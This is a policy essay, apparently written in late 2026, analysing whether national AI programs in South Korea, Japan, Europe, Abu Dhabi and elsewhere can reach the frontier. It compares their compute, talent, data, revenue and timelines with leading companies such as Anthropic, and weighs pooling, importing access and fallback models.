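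Epoch estimates that the five leading American companies together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A government with enough money could have bought or rented some of the rest, but it would have had to outbid others, because the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. Short contracts cost the most. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $5 billion in the third quarter for computing booked at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals. Grants rarely run long enough to get the cheaper terms. South Korea, which rents for six months at a time, pays about $6.80 per B200-hour.

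#### Nvidia and American licences

A national data centre does not end dependence on the United States. CNAS found Nvidia's chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. More than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

The American government can use this dependence. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the Emirates and several other Middle Eastern countries, so Abu Dhabi's access to the best chips has depended on Washington's approval as well as money. BCG recounts that in June 2026 Washington also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from a model released days earlier, and the company had to suspend the model for every customer. Governments that already feared losing access to American AI could cite that order, but a domestic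 model trained on Nvidia's chips protects them only until they need new chips.

### People

Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to Abecassis and colleagues. They argue that a group of these countries could "call home" many of those researchers with good salaries, enough computing power and an inspiring purpose.

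The figure includes people who work abroad, such as a French researcher in California or a Chinese one in Toronto. It shows how many people these countries could approach, which is far more than they employ. A researcher who leaves a frontier company also has far fewer chips to work with. That gives anyone who wants to test ideas at full scale a strong professional reason to stay, however good the salary elsewhere, so I doubt a government can recruit many such people before it has the computing power.

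Meta is the best available test of whether money can attract the missing researchers. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues cited Meta as a developer that had abundant computing and data but still struggled, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta was already trying to recruit more, and Epoch recounts that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, close to Anthropic's best models. Seventeen months earlier, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had been far from the frontier.

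This suggests that money can buy talent quickly, though Meta also signed large contracts for extra computing in the same period, so pay was not the only change. It could also offer recruits computing equivalent to about a million H100s. No government has tried anything similar. India's BharatGen consortium planned to spend under $28 million on staff for its whole project.

The evidence that programs brought researchers home is anecdotal. Two of BLOOM's designers went to work on Falcon, and MBZUAI's offices abroad let researchers work for it without moving to Abu Dhabi. Moonshot's founder returned to China from the United States, but to start companies rather than to join a national program.

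Experience seems to matter more than team size. Motif's team was a third the size of K2 Horizon's. SK Telecom got less out of its chips than DeepSeek had from worse ones, because SK Telecom's engineers had not done such a training run before.

### Data

A shortage of pretraining text has probably not held back many programs. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data for frontier models is already public. Apertus lost little text by respecting website owners' objections, and Abu Dhabi used foreign open models to generate much of its text. The main exception is the Dutch GPT-NL project, which accepted only lawfully obtained text.

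Post-training data are scarce. One kind is answers and corrections by paid experts, which Abecassis and colleagues call the most expensive data and the hardest to get, because companies usually own them. Another is reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check, such as a broken program and the tests it must pass. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro mainly by training it more in such environments.

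K2 Horizon gained more on command-line tasks from other developers' answers than from its own team's reinforcement learning, which suggests that national programs can lack rich training environments. A team with richer environments of its own would have relied less on other developers' answers.

Companies also learn from their users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and their complaints, ratings and abandoned conversations show it where its models fail. Most public programs release their weights for anyone to download, so the developer can't see how people use them. The Apertus team would learn of a mistake only if someone wrote to them. Sarvam and SK Telecom can learn more from their users because they run services themselves.

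### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the number a year earlier at 950. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

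A frontier company can use its income to pay for the chips that train its next model. At the end of 2025 Anthropic collected less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it was collecting $2.08, and in the third, when it spent heavily on short-term computing, about $1.70. If a ministry funds a model with a grant and the model succeeds, the ministry still has to find the money for the next one in another budget.

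Anthropic's revenue came late, though. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, so investors funded the company until customers could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On those figures, it reached the frontier with about $10 billion of investors' cash, because customers paid for most of the rest and the company paid its staff partly in shares. Several governments could spend $10 billion, but a program without customers would have to cover all the costs, which for Anthropic were $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

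Investors are also ready to give Anthropic more money before it needs it. The company planned in November to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $62 billion before fees.

This way of paying for models could still fail. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic has fixed bills while its customers can leave at any time. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027. That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it has to keep growing to cover those bills and its other costs. Nolan (2026),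 in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that price cuts and discounts had already reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next.

Companies that follow the frontier are in a weaker position even if they have customers. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that the cost of following rises with the cost of the frontier, while most of the revenue goes to the leading developers, so followers lose more money each year. Aleph Alpha's history fits this argument. Zhipu fits it less well, because investors valued it highly for what they expected it to earn, although its revenue was tiny. A government that wants its national champion to survive after the grant ends has to persuade investors that the company will earn money too. India has managed this with Sarvam, on a much smaller scale.

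### Speed

Leicht also argues that the most ambitious projects outside the two leading countries plan to match the capacity America had a year earlier. The table lists the delays in four programs.

| Program | Government's commitment | Months until the main chips | Months until a first large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | June 2025 | a few | 6 |
| OpenEuroLLM | February 2025 | 10 | more than 13 |
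| IndiaAI Mission (Sarvam) | March 2024 | 13 | 23 |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | November 2023 | at least 13 | more than 13 |

South Korea was the fastest, partly because SK Telecom bought its own chips for A.X K1 instead of waiting for the state's. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between March and October 2026, about one every two months. At that pace, it would have made about 11 releases in India's 23 months.

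A delay also shrinks a fixed chip order's share of the world's new computing power. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, so if a government budgets for a set number of chips and receives them 13 months later, their share will have fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The same delay does much less harm to a program that adapts foreign models, because the base models improve while it waits.

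### The scarcest input in each country

| Country | What it had enough of | What it lacked most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | computing | experience and data for post-training | twice the training compute of DeepSeek V3, 19 points lower on MMLU |
| India | subsidised chips | time and experience | published models needed at most 7% of Sarvam's chip award |
| Japan | money for data centres | money for any one model | ten recipients shared the 6% that went to models |
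| Singapore | regional text and skilled staff | a strong base model of its own | free foreign models gave it most of its ability |
| South Korea | engineers and large companies | chips, if the goal is parity | about 2,000 H100-equivalents per team |

More chips would not have helped Switzerland or India much at first. I am most confident about these two countries because I can compare the computing they had with the models they produced. Whether more chips would have helped South Korea depends on the goal. Motif came within about nine months of the frontier with some 700 chips, so a team can follow the frontier with what the state supplied, but no amount of skill is likely to make up for a 250-fold difference in training compute.

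### Abu Dhabi and the limits of money

Abu Dhabi has the best example of a national program that did not lack money. Its sovereign funds manage well over a trillion dollars, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan lead the world in disclosed AI investment. Abu Dhabi also kept trying, with two institutes and several generations of models.

Its training runs hardly grew, however. The largest K2 Horizon run used only about a tenth more compute than Falcon-180B had three years earlier. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grew about 25 times in the roughly two years from GPT-4 to Grok 4. K2 Horizon's flagship used less compute than Falcon-180B but came much closer to the frontier than Falcon had, mostly because of published methods and Chinese teacher models, both of which were free.

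Abu Dhabi got close to the frontier without spending much on training, and nobody knows what it could do if it spent as much as a frontier company. Export licences may have limited its supply of chips, and it had to open offices abroad to reach experienced researchers. It may also have decided that frontier models were a poor investment for a small state. Some of its money went to American frontier AI. BCG lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the leaders of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Japan's SoftBank is another, so investors from both of the top-spending countries backed an American developer.

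The country with the most to spend per citizen has nearly the best national model, but Motif reached the same score three weeks earlier with perhaps $17 million in chips. Differences in wealth therefore explain little among programs that want to follow the frontier. Matching the frontier companies would cost far more. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's total computing bill quadruples each year. If its spending on research computing grew at the same rate, it rose from $4.1 billion in 2025 to about $16 billion in 2026. Abu Dhabi could afford that for a few years, but it would also need US permission to import the chips and enough experienced people to use them.

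## The plans of late 2026 to reach the frontier itself

South Korea and Japan each plan to put billions of dollars into one national effort to build a leading model, far more than any earlier program spent on training. South Korea's effort starts in March 2027, and most of Japan's chips will start running in June 2028, so neither has any results yet. The budgets and chip orders are detailed enough to estimate what each country could train.

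### Why South Korea changed its plan

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Korean officials trace their change of plan to that month. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the government and Korean companies agreed that the competition had since entered a completely different phase, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

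Ryu said the ministry had to choose between a mid-tier model and one that could compete with the best, and between giving rival companies more chips and pooling everything. The companies in the national contest told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling. The contest had instead split the chips among teams and then discarded the losers' work.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told parliament that the country also needed a frontier program to respond to cybersecurity threats, Lee reports. Mythos strengthened that argument because Anthropic, a foreign company, was deciding who could use the model to check their own systems for flaws.

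Planning began well before the officials explained it in public. The ministry reportedly sent a draft budget to the fiscal authorities on 29 May, less than two months after the Mythos preview and before the contest's second evaluation in August. Bae said he had proposed the program himself (Seo 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*).

The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. But the new program would supply at least 10,000 chips, compared with about 1,000 for each contest team, and Bae feared accusations of favouritism. He therefore opened the program to new applicants and made the state a shareholder instead of a donor (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, confirms that teams outside the current finalists can apply. Motif, which the ministry had eliminated even though it had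 the best benchmark score, could therefore return.

### What 4.7 trillion won buys

The South Korean government plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). The ministry's budget allots 3.85 trillion won to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data (Seo, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

That is 385 million won, or about $285,000, per chip. mt.co.kr's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026) reports a budget of 27.5 billion won per rack. Nvidia puts 72 Rubin chips in a rack, so 140 racks would hold 10,080 chips and cost exactly 3.85 trillion won.

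Buying chips is probably better value than renting them. The state pays about $6.80 an hour to rent a B200, and Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at about 3.5 times the training speed of the B200's generation. Renting the equivalent of one Rubin would cost about $208,000 a year, so the purchase would pay for itself in about 16 months, not counting electricity, buildings and staff.

If a B200 counts as two H100s and a Rubin as seven, the Korean order of 10,000 Rubins is worth about 70,000 H100s. That is nearly 12 times what the three contest teams have together, but about 6% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The 10,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at the speed SK Telecom planned for each B200 in its A.X K2 run, scaled up for the newer chips. That is 80 times the training compute of A.X K1 and a third of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released in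 July 2025.

#### Data and people

The data budget is meant to buy about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality text, at roughly $590 per million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. A specialist who earned $50 an hour and wrote 500 words an hour would charge $75,000 to write that many, so experts can write only a small part of the text. But the budgeted price is hundreds of times the cost of generating text with a model. The ministry will probably have to mix licensed material, checked synthetic text and a small amount of expert work.

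One trillion tokens is a tenth of what SK Telecom used to pretrain A.X K1, but three times what Abu Dhabi's team used in the last stage of K2 Horizon's post-training. That stage produced most of the model's gains on tasks with tools. If the data are good, they may be the most useful item in the budget.

The ministry also set aside 25 billion won ($19 million) for a program to develop frontier AI talent, less than a hundredth of the sum for chips. Total spending on people will be higher, since participating companies will pay their own engineers. But SK Telecom already wasted a good deal of computation on A.X K1 through inexperience, and the same mistakes on 10,000 chips would waste more.

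#### The target and the investors

Ryu's stated target is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. President Lee Jae Myung described a higher goal in his November budget speech, calling a Korean model with world-leading performance a national strategic asset (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The two goals were close on public tests that autumn, when only one American model scored above Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the Intelligence Index.

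The gap between Kimi K3 and the newest American models is wider in cybersecurity, Bae's main practical reason for the program. Kimi K3 was well behind them at writing exploits, so a Korean model could match it and still be a poor defence against attackers using a model like Mythos.

The target also makes it harder to attract investors. Nam reports that companies must match the state's investment with private money, and by 23 October the plan had grown to about 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion ($8 billion) from private investors. The state wants equity so that the public can share in any profit. But Chinese open models are free to download, so a company that met the target would have to earn a return on 16 trillion won by selling something people could get for free.

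Yoo (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that the criteria for choosing companies and the form of support were still unclear in mid-October. One possible source of income is the state. A separate 250-billion-won program will pay three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to offer chatbots and agents based on Korean models to as many as 10 million people a day. Those users would also give developers feedback that most national programs lack.

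#### The vote of 2 December

The National Assembly passed a record 2027 budget of 825 trillion won ($621 billion) on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to Park (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*.

Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reports that South Korea's funding for frontier AI is to come through the new Future Response Fund. The fund collects extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the main opposition party wanted to use that revenue to repay government debt instead, and the parties agreed to cut the spending program from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

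The frontier program probably survived intact. The reduction came mainly from moving 11 items, including child allowances, marriage grants and rental housing for young people, to other parts of the budget (Lim 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*). The fund's account for growth industries still has 13.7 trillion won.

The opposition mostly objected to how the government had made the decision. The lawmaker Park Jeong-ha said a budget of about 4 trillion won was based on three pages of documents, and compared the program to the Daejang-dong property scandal (Song, 2026, *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*). Bae replied that he had submitted every official record, but that officials had not taken minutes at some meetings.

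Money after 2028 is a bigger problem. The National Assembly Budget Office expects the extra tax revenue to continue in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. The fund will have reserves of about 129 trillion won, so the program could continue, but it will need new chips around then and will have to compete for the reserves with pensions, housing and other spending. The revenue also depends on a chip boom created largely by the American AI companies' own spending.

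### Japan's Noetra

Japan plans to use more chips and start later. According to NEC's press release of 17 July 2026, Noetra, a company with 44 investors, can receive up to 1 trillion yen ($6.7 billion) over five years, including 387.3 billion yen ($2.6 billion) in the first. The first-year amount is about 40 times the budget for the first round of GENIAC, Japan's earlier subsidy program.

Noetra plans to have about 27,500 Rubin chips running from June 2028. At South Korea's price they would cost about $7.8 billion, more than all the public funding, so investors will have to pay a large share or Noetra will have to rent the chips. Together they would have the computing power of about 190,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the Korean estimate, a 100-day training run on all of them would perform about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

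By then Grok 4 will be three years old. If frontier training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs of mid-2028 will use about 64 times as much compute as Grok 4 did. If chip sales keep growing at their recent rate, the order's share of the world's new computing power will shrink to about a sixth of its original size in the 23 months between the press release and the start of the cluster.

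Noetra is focusing on AI for robots and other machines, which Japanese officials call physical AI, and that timetable is a good reason not to compete for the best chatbot. A language model learns mostly from text that anyone can collect from the web. A model that controls a robot arm also needs records of movements, forces and mistakes. Japan is one of the largest makers of industrial robots and has many factories where companies could collect these records. Its shrinking workforce should also create demand for such robots.

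The drawback is that robots benefit from general ability too. To interpret a vague instruction, a robot needs much of the knowledge in a language model, and a foreign company with a much stronger general model could buy or collect factory data. Noetra's best chance is therefore to get exclusive data from its investors before the 2028 cluster starts. Until then it has to train on other chips.

### Europe's machines and Europe's missing developer

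The European Union's plan starts with computing power. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which it wants to build with private investors. In about 11 days, one gigafactory would provide as much computing time as the 27 million GPU-hours that EuroHPC awarded to OpenGPT-X, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM.

Building a gigafactory does not in itself produce a European frontier model, because its customers might use it to run American models or adapt Chinese ones. The Commission has a separate competition for European teams to build a frontier model, supported mainly with time on public supercomputers. The earlier consortia used the same method but had less ambitious goals.

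Computing was not the main constraint on Europe's public models, as the comparison of Apertus with DeepSeek V3 showed. Gigafactories would matter once a European team was good enough at data and post-training to use them, and the competition may help find such a team. South Korea found Motif through its contest, but then gave that finding too little weight.

### The $500 billion estimate

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay.

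| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | $3.5 billion | up to $6.7 billion |
| Rubin chips | 10,000 | about 27,500 |
| H100-equivalents | about 70,000 | about 190,000 |
| $500 billion divided by the public money | 143 | 75 |
| Delay that the public money would cover, at Leicht's rate | 6 days | 12 days |

With the planned private investment, South Korea's total would be about $12 billion, and the first ratio would fall to 42.

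Leicht's figure comes to $125 billion a year, about a fifth of South Korea's government budget and about three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's computing spending kept quadrupling every year, the company alone would spend $500 billion in a little over two years. Whether the estimate is high or low depends on whether spending levels off or keeps growing as it has.

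South Korea's best reply is that Leicht is estimating the cost of a different goal. Moonshot and Zhipu came close to the frontier with far less than $500 billion. Zhipu spent about $180 million on computing for research and training in the first half of 2025, and the $12 billion Korean plan, which includes private money, is more than 30 times that annual rate. On this view, $12 billion is plenty to match the best Chinese open models.

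The weakness of the reply is that the Chinese companies' costs are rising too. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek V3, and Moonshot reportedly depends on rented American chips to stay on schedule. The Chinese companies also had years of practice and, if the American accusations are right, many answers from American models. South Korea could buy the chips but would have to gain the practice by using them.

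### Pooling

The Oxford *Blueprint* by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argues that countries whose budgets are too small on their own could combine them. Countries other than the United States and China, it argues, could together gather enough computing power and talent for an advanced program.

The case is stronger than their computing figures suggest. They counted only 79,000 H100-equivalents in the six G7 members other than the United States, but the Korean and Japanese orders would add about 260,000 more. Both countries are also now willing to pay for training on a scale that was only a proposal in 2025. South Korea, Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU together have an economy of over $30 trillion a year, so Leicht's $125 billion a year would be about 0.4% of it. A coalition could afford that, but no member could easily afford it alone.

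Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier will keep moving while a coalition organises. This is the most serious problem with pooling. Governments would have to agree on a site, a budget, a chief executive, who may use the model and what happens when a member leaves. At Leicht's rate, 18 months of negotiation would add $300 billion to the cost. OpenEuroLLM, with only 20 partners and a small budget, scheduled its first models for 18 months after it started.

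Supporters of pooling can reasonably reply that OpenEuroLLM is a poor comparison because it divided the work among institutions on four different supercomputers. A coalition could instead pool only money and chips, and pay one company to do the work at one site. South Korea and Japan are trying this within their own borders. South Korea has one program in place of rival teams, and Japan has 44 investors behind a single company, Noetra. If Noetra's investors can agree on data, priorities and ownership, a similar arrangement between states will look more promising.

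Success could also strain a coalition. A frontier model as good as Mythos at breaking into computers would be a military asset, and members might not trust one another with it. The country hosting the chips could cut off the others' access, which is what they fear Washington would do.

### Buying access

Leicht's alternative is for most countries to import frontier AI and work on making the supply reliable. A country that imports gets the best model now and pays only for what it uses. It can spend the money it saves on putting AI to work in hospitals, courts and factories, which would produce most of the economic benefit anyway.

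The obvious objection to relying on a foreign model is the American order of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended a new model for all its customers. A country whose tax office or power grid depended on that model would have had no warning. Anthropic's selective release of Mythos is a milder version of the same problem, since even a friendly government could not simply buy it.

A counterargument is that a country with its own model would still depend on Washington for its next Nvidia chips, so it would do better to make itself hard to cut off. South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each could trade continued supply for guaranteed access.

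That reply is right about the next generation of chips but overlooks timing. An order that ends access to a hosted model takes effect within hours. A ban on chip sales leaves installed chips running for years, which gives the owner of a cluster and a model time to negotiate.

### A fallback below the frontier

*Against Comparative Advantage* uses this difference to argue for a middle position, a national model below the frontier that serves as a fallback. In the textbook account of trade, a country should import whatever others make more cheaply. That advice assumes the seller will keep selling. If the seller might stop, a worse domestic product can be worth having, because it limits the damage from a cutoff and so weakens the threat of one.

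A simple calculation shows when the fallback is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance of losing access to frontier models in a given year, and *V* what that access is worth to the country each year. Let *n* be the share of that value that a national model would preserve, and *o* the share that the best free open model would preserve. The national model is then worth

p × (n − o) × V

a year as insurance. Suppose that frontier AI is worth $40 billion a year to South Korea, or about 2% of its economy, and that the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year. If the national model would preserve a tenth more of the value than a free one, the insurance is worth $200 million a year. If it would preserve four-tenths more, the insurance is worth $800 million a year, and the state's $3.5 billion would pay off in a little over four years.

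So far the difference between *n* and *o* has been close to zero or negative. K2 Horizon and Motif 3, the best national models, scored four points below GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. A government that wants a fallback today should therefore keep copies of the best open models, enough chips to run them, and staff who can adapt them, which costs far less than training a new model.

The case for a national model improves if suppliers stop publishing open models. Copies of GLM-5.2 would keep working, but *o* would shrink every month as the frontier advanced. Several countries could insure against that by jointly training an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The Korean and Japanese clusters combined could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in less than three months. Each country could then adapt the shared model, as Singapore adapts models from Google and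 Nvidia, without relying on a foreign company to keep publishing.

A shared model deliberately kept behind the frontier would avoid most of the problems of pooling at the frontier. It would be less dangerous, so members would have less reason to withhold it, and a few months' delay would not ruin it. But it would be hard to defend politically, because ministers would have to explain why citizens should pay for a second-rate model while better ones are still free.

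### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have mostly funded computing and companies, and neither has commissioned a national frontier model. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. It also set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to back domestic companies and research. Canada's 2024 budget included C$2 billion for AI computing, and the government later gave Cohere up to C$240 million to help pay for its use of a new data centre.

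This approach spreads the risk. If a start-up fails, the supercomputer can serve another one, and the government doesn't have to pick a single national AI developer. It also suits countries with strong universities, whose graduates might otherwise leave for lack of chips.

The weakness of relying on private companies is that they can change hands. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, so Britain has had one of the world's leading AI developers in its capital for over a decade without controlling the company's models. Cohere's planned merger with Aleph Alpha would leave the Canadian and German governments sharing an interest in one company. Defenders of this approach can answer that Britain still has the researchers, the jobs and an informed government, and that a state-owned DeepMind would probably have had far fewer chips.

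### The assumptions that decide the matter

The largest disagreement is over how fast the cost of reaching the frontier will rise. Leicht's penalty for delay implies that this cost rises 40% in a year, from $500 billion to $700 billion. Anthropic's computing bill has been quadrupling each year. If that continues, even a rich coalition would fall further behind as it spent. If shortages of chips, electricity or investors' money slow the leaders, a steady spender could catch up, and the Korean and Japanese clusters would keep their value for longer.

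A model a few months behind the frontier can do nearly everything needed for translation, office work and most software, and the money South Korea has approved is ample if that is the goal. But when defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest model, a few months may decide whether the defense succeeds. Bae's case for a frontier program depends on the delay mattering this much, while Ryu's target of matching Chinese open models makes sense only if a model slightly behind is good enough.

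Open weights matter just as much. Every cheap option, including the fallback, depends on companies in the United States and China continuing to give away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta and Alibaba have signalled that they may publish less, and the American chip rule of November 2026 could slow Chinese releases. A government cannot control any of this, but it can prepare by keeping a team that knows how to train a large model. Such a team is the part of the Korean and Japanese plans most likely to be worth the money even if neither country reaches the frontier.
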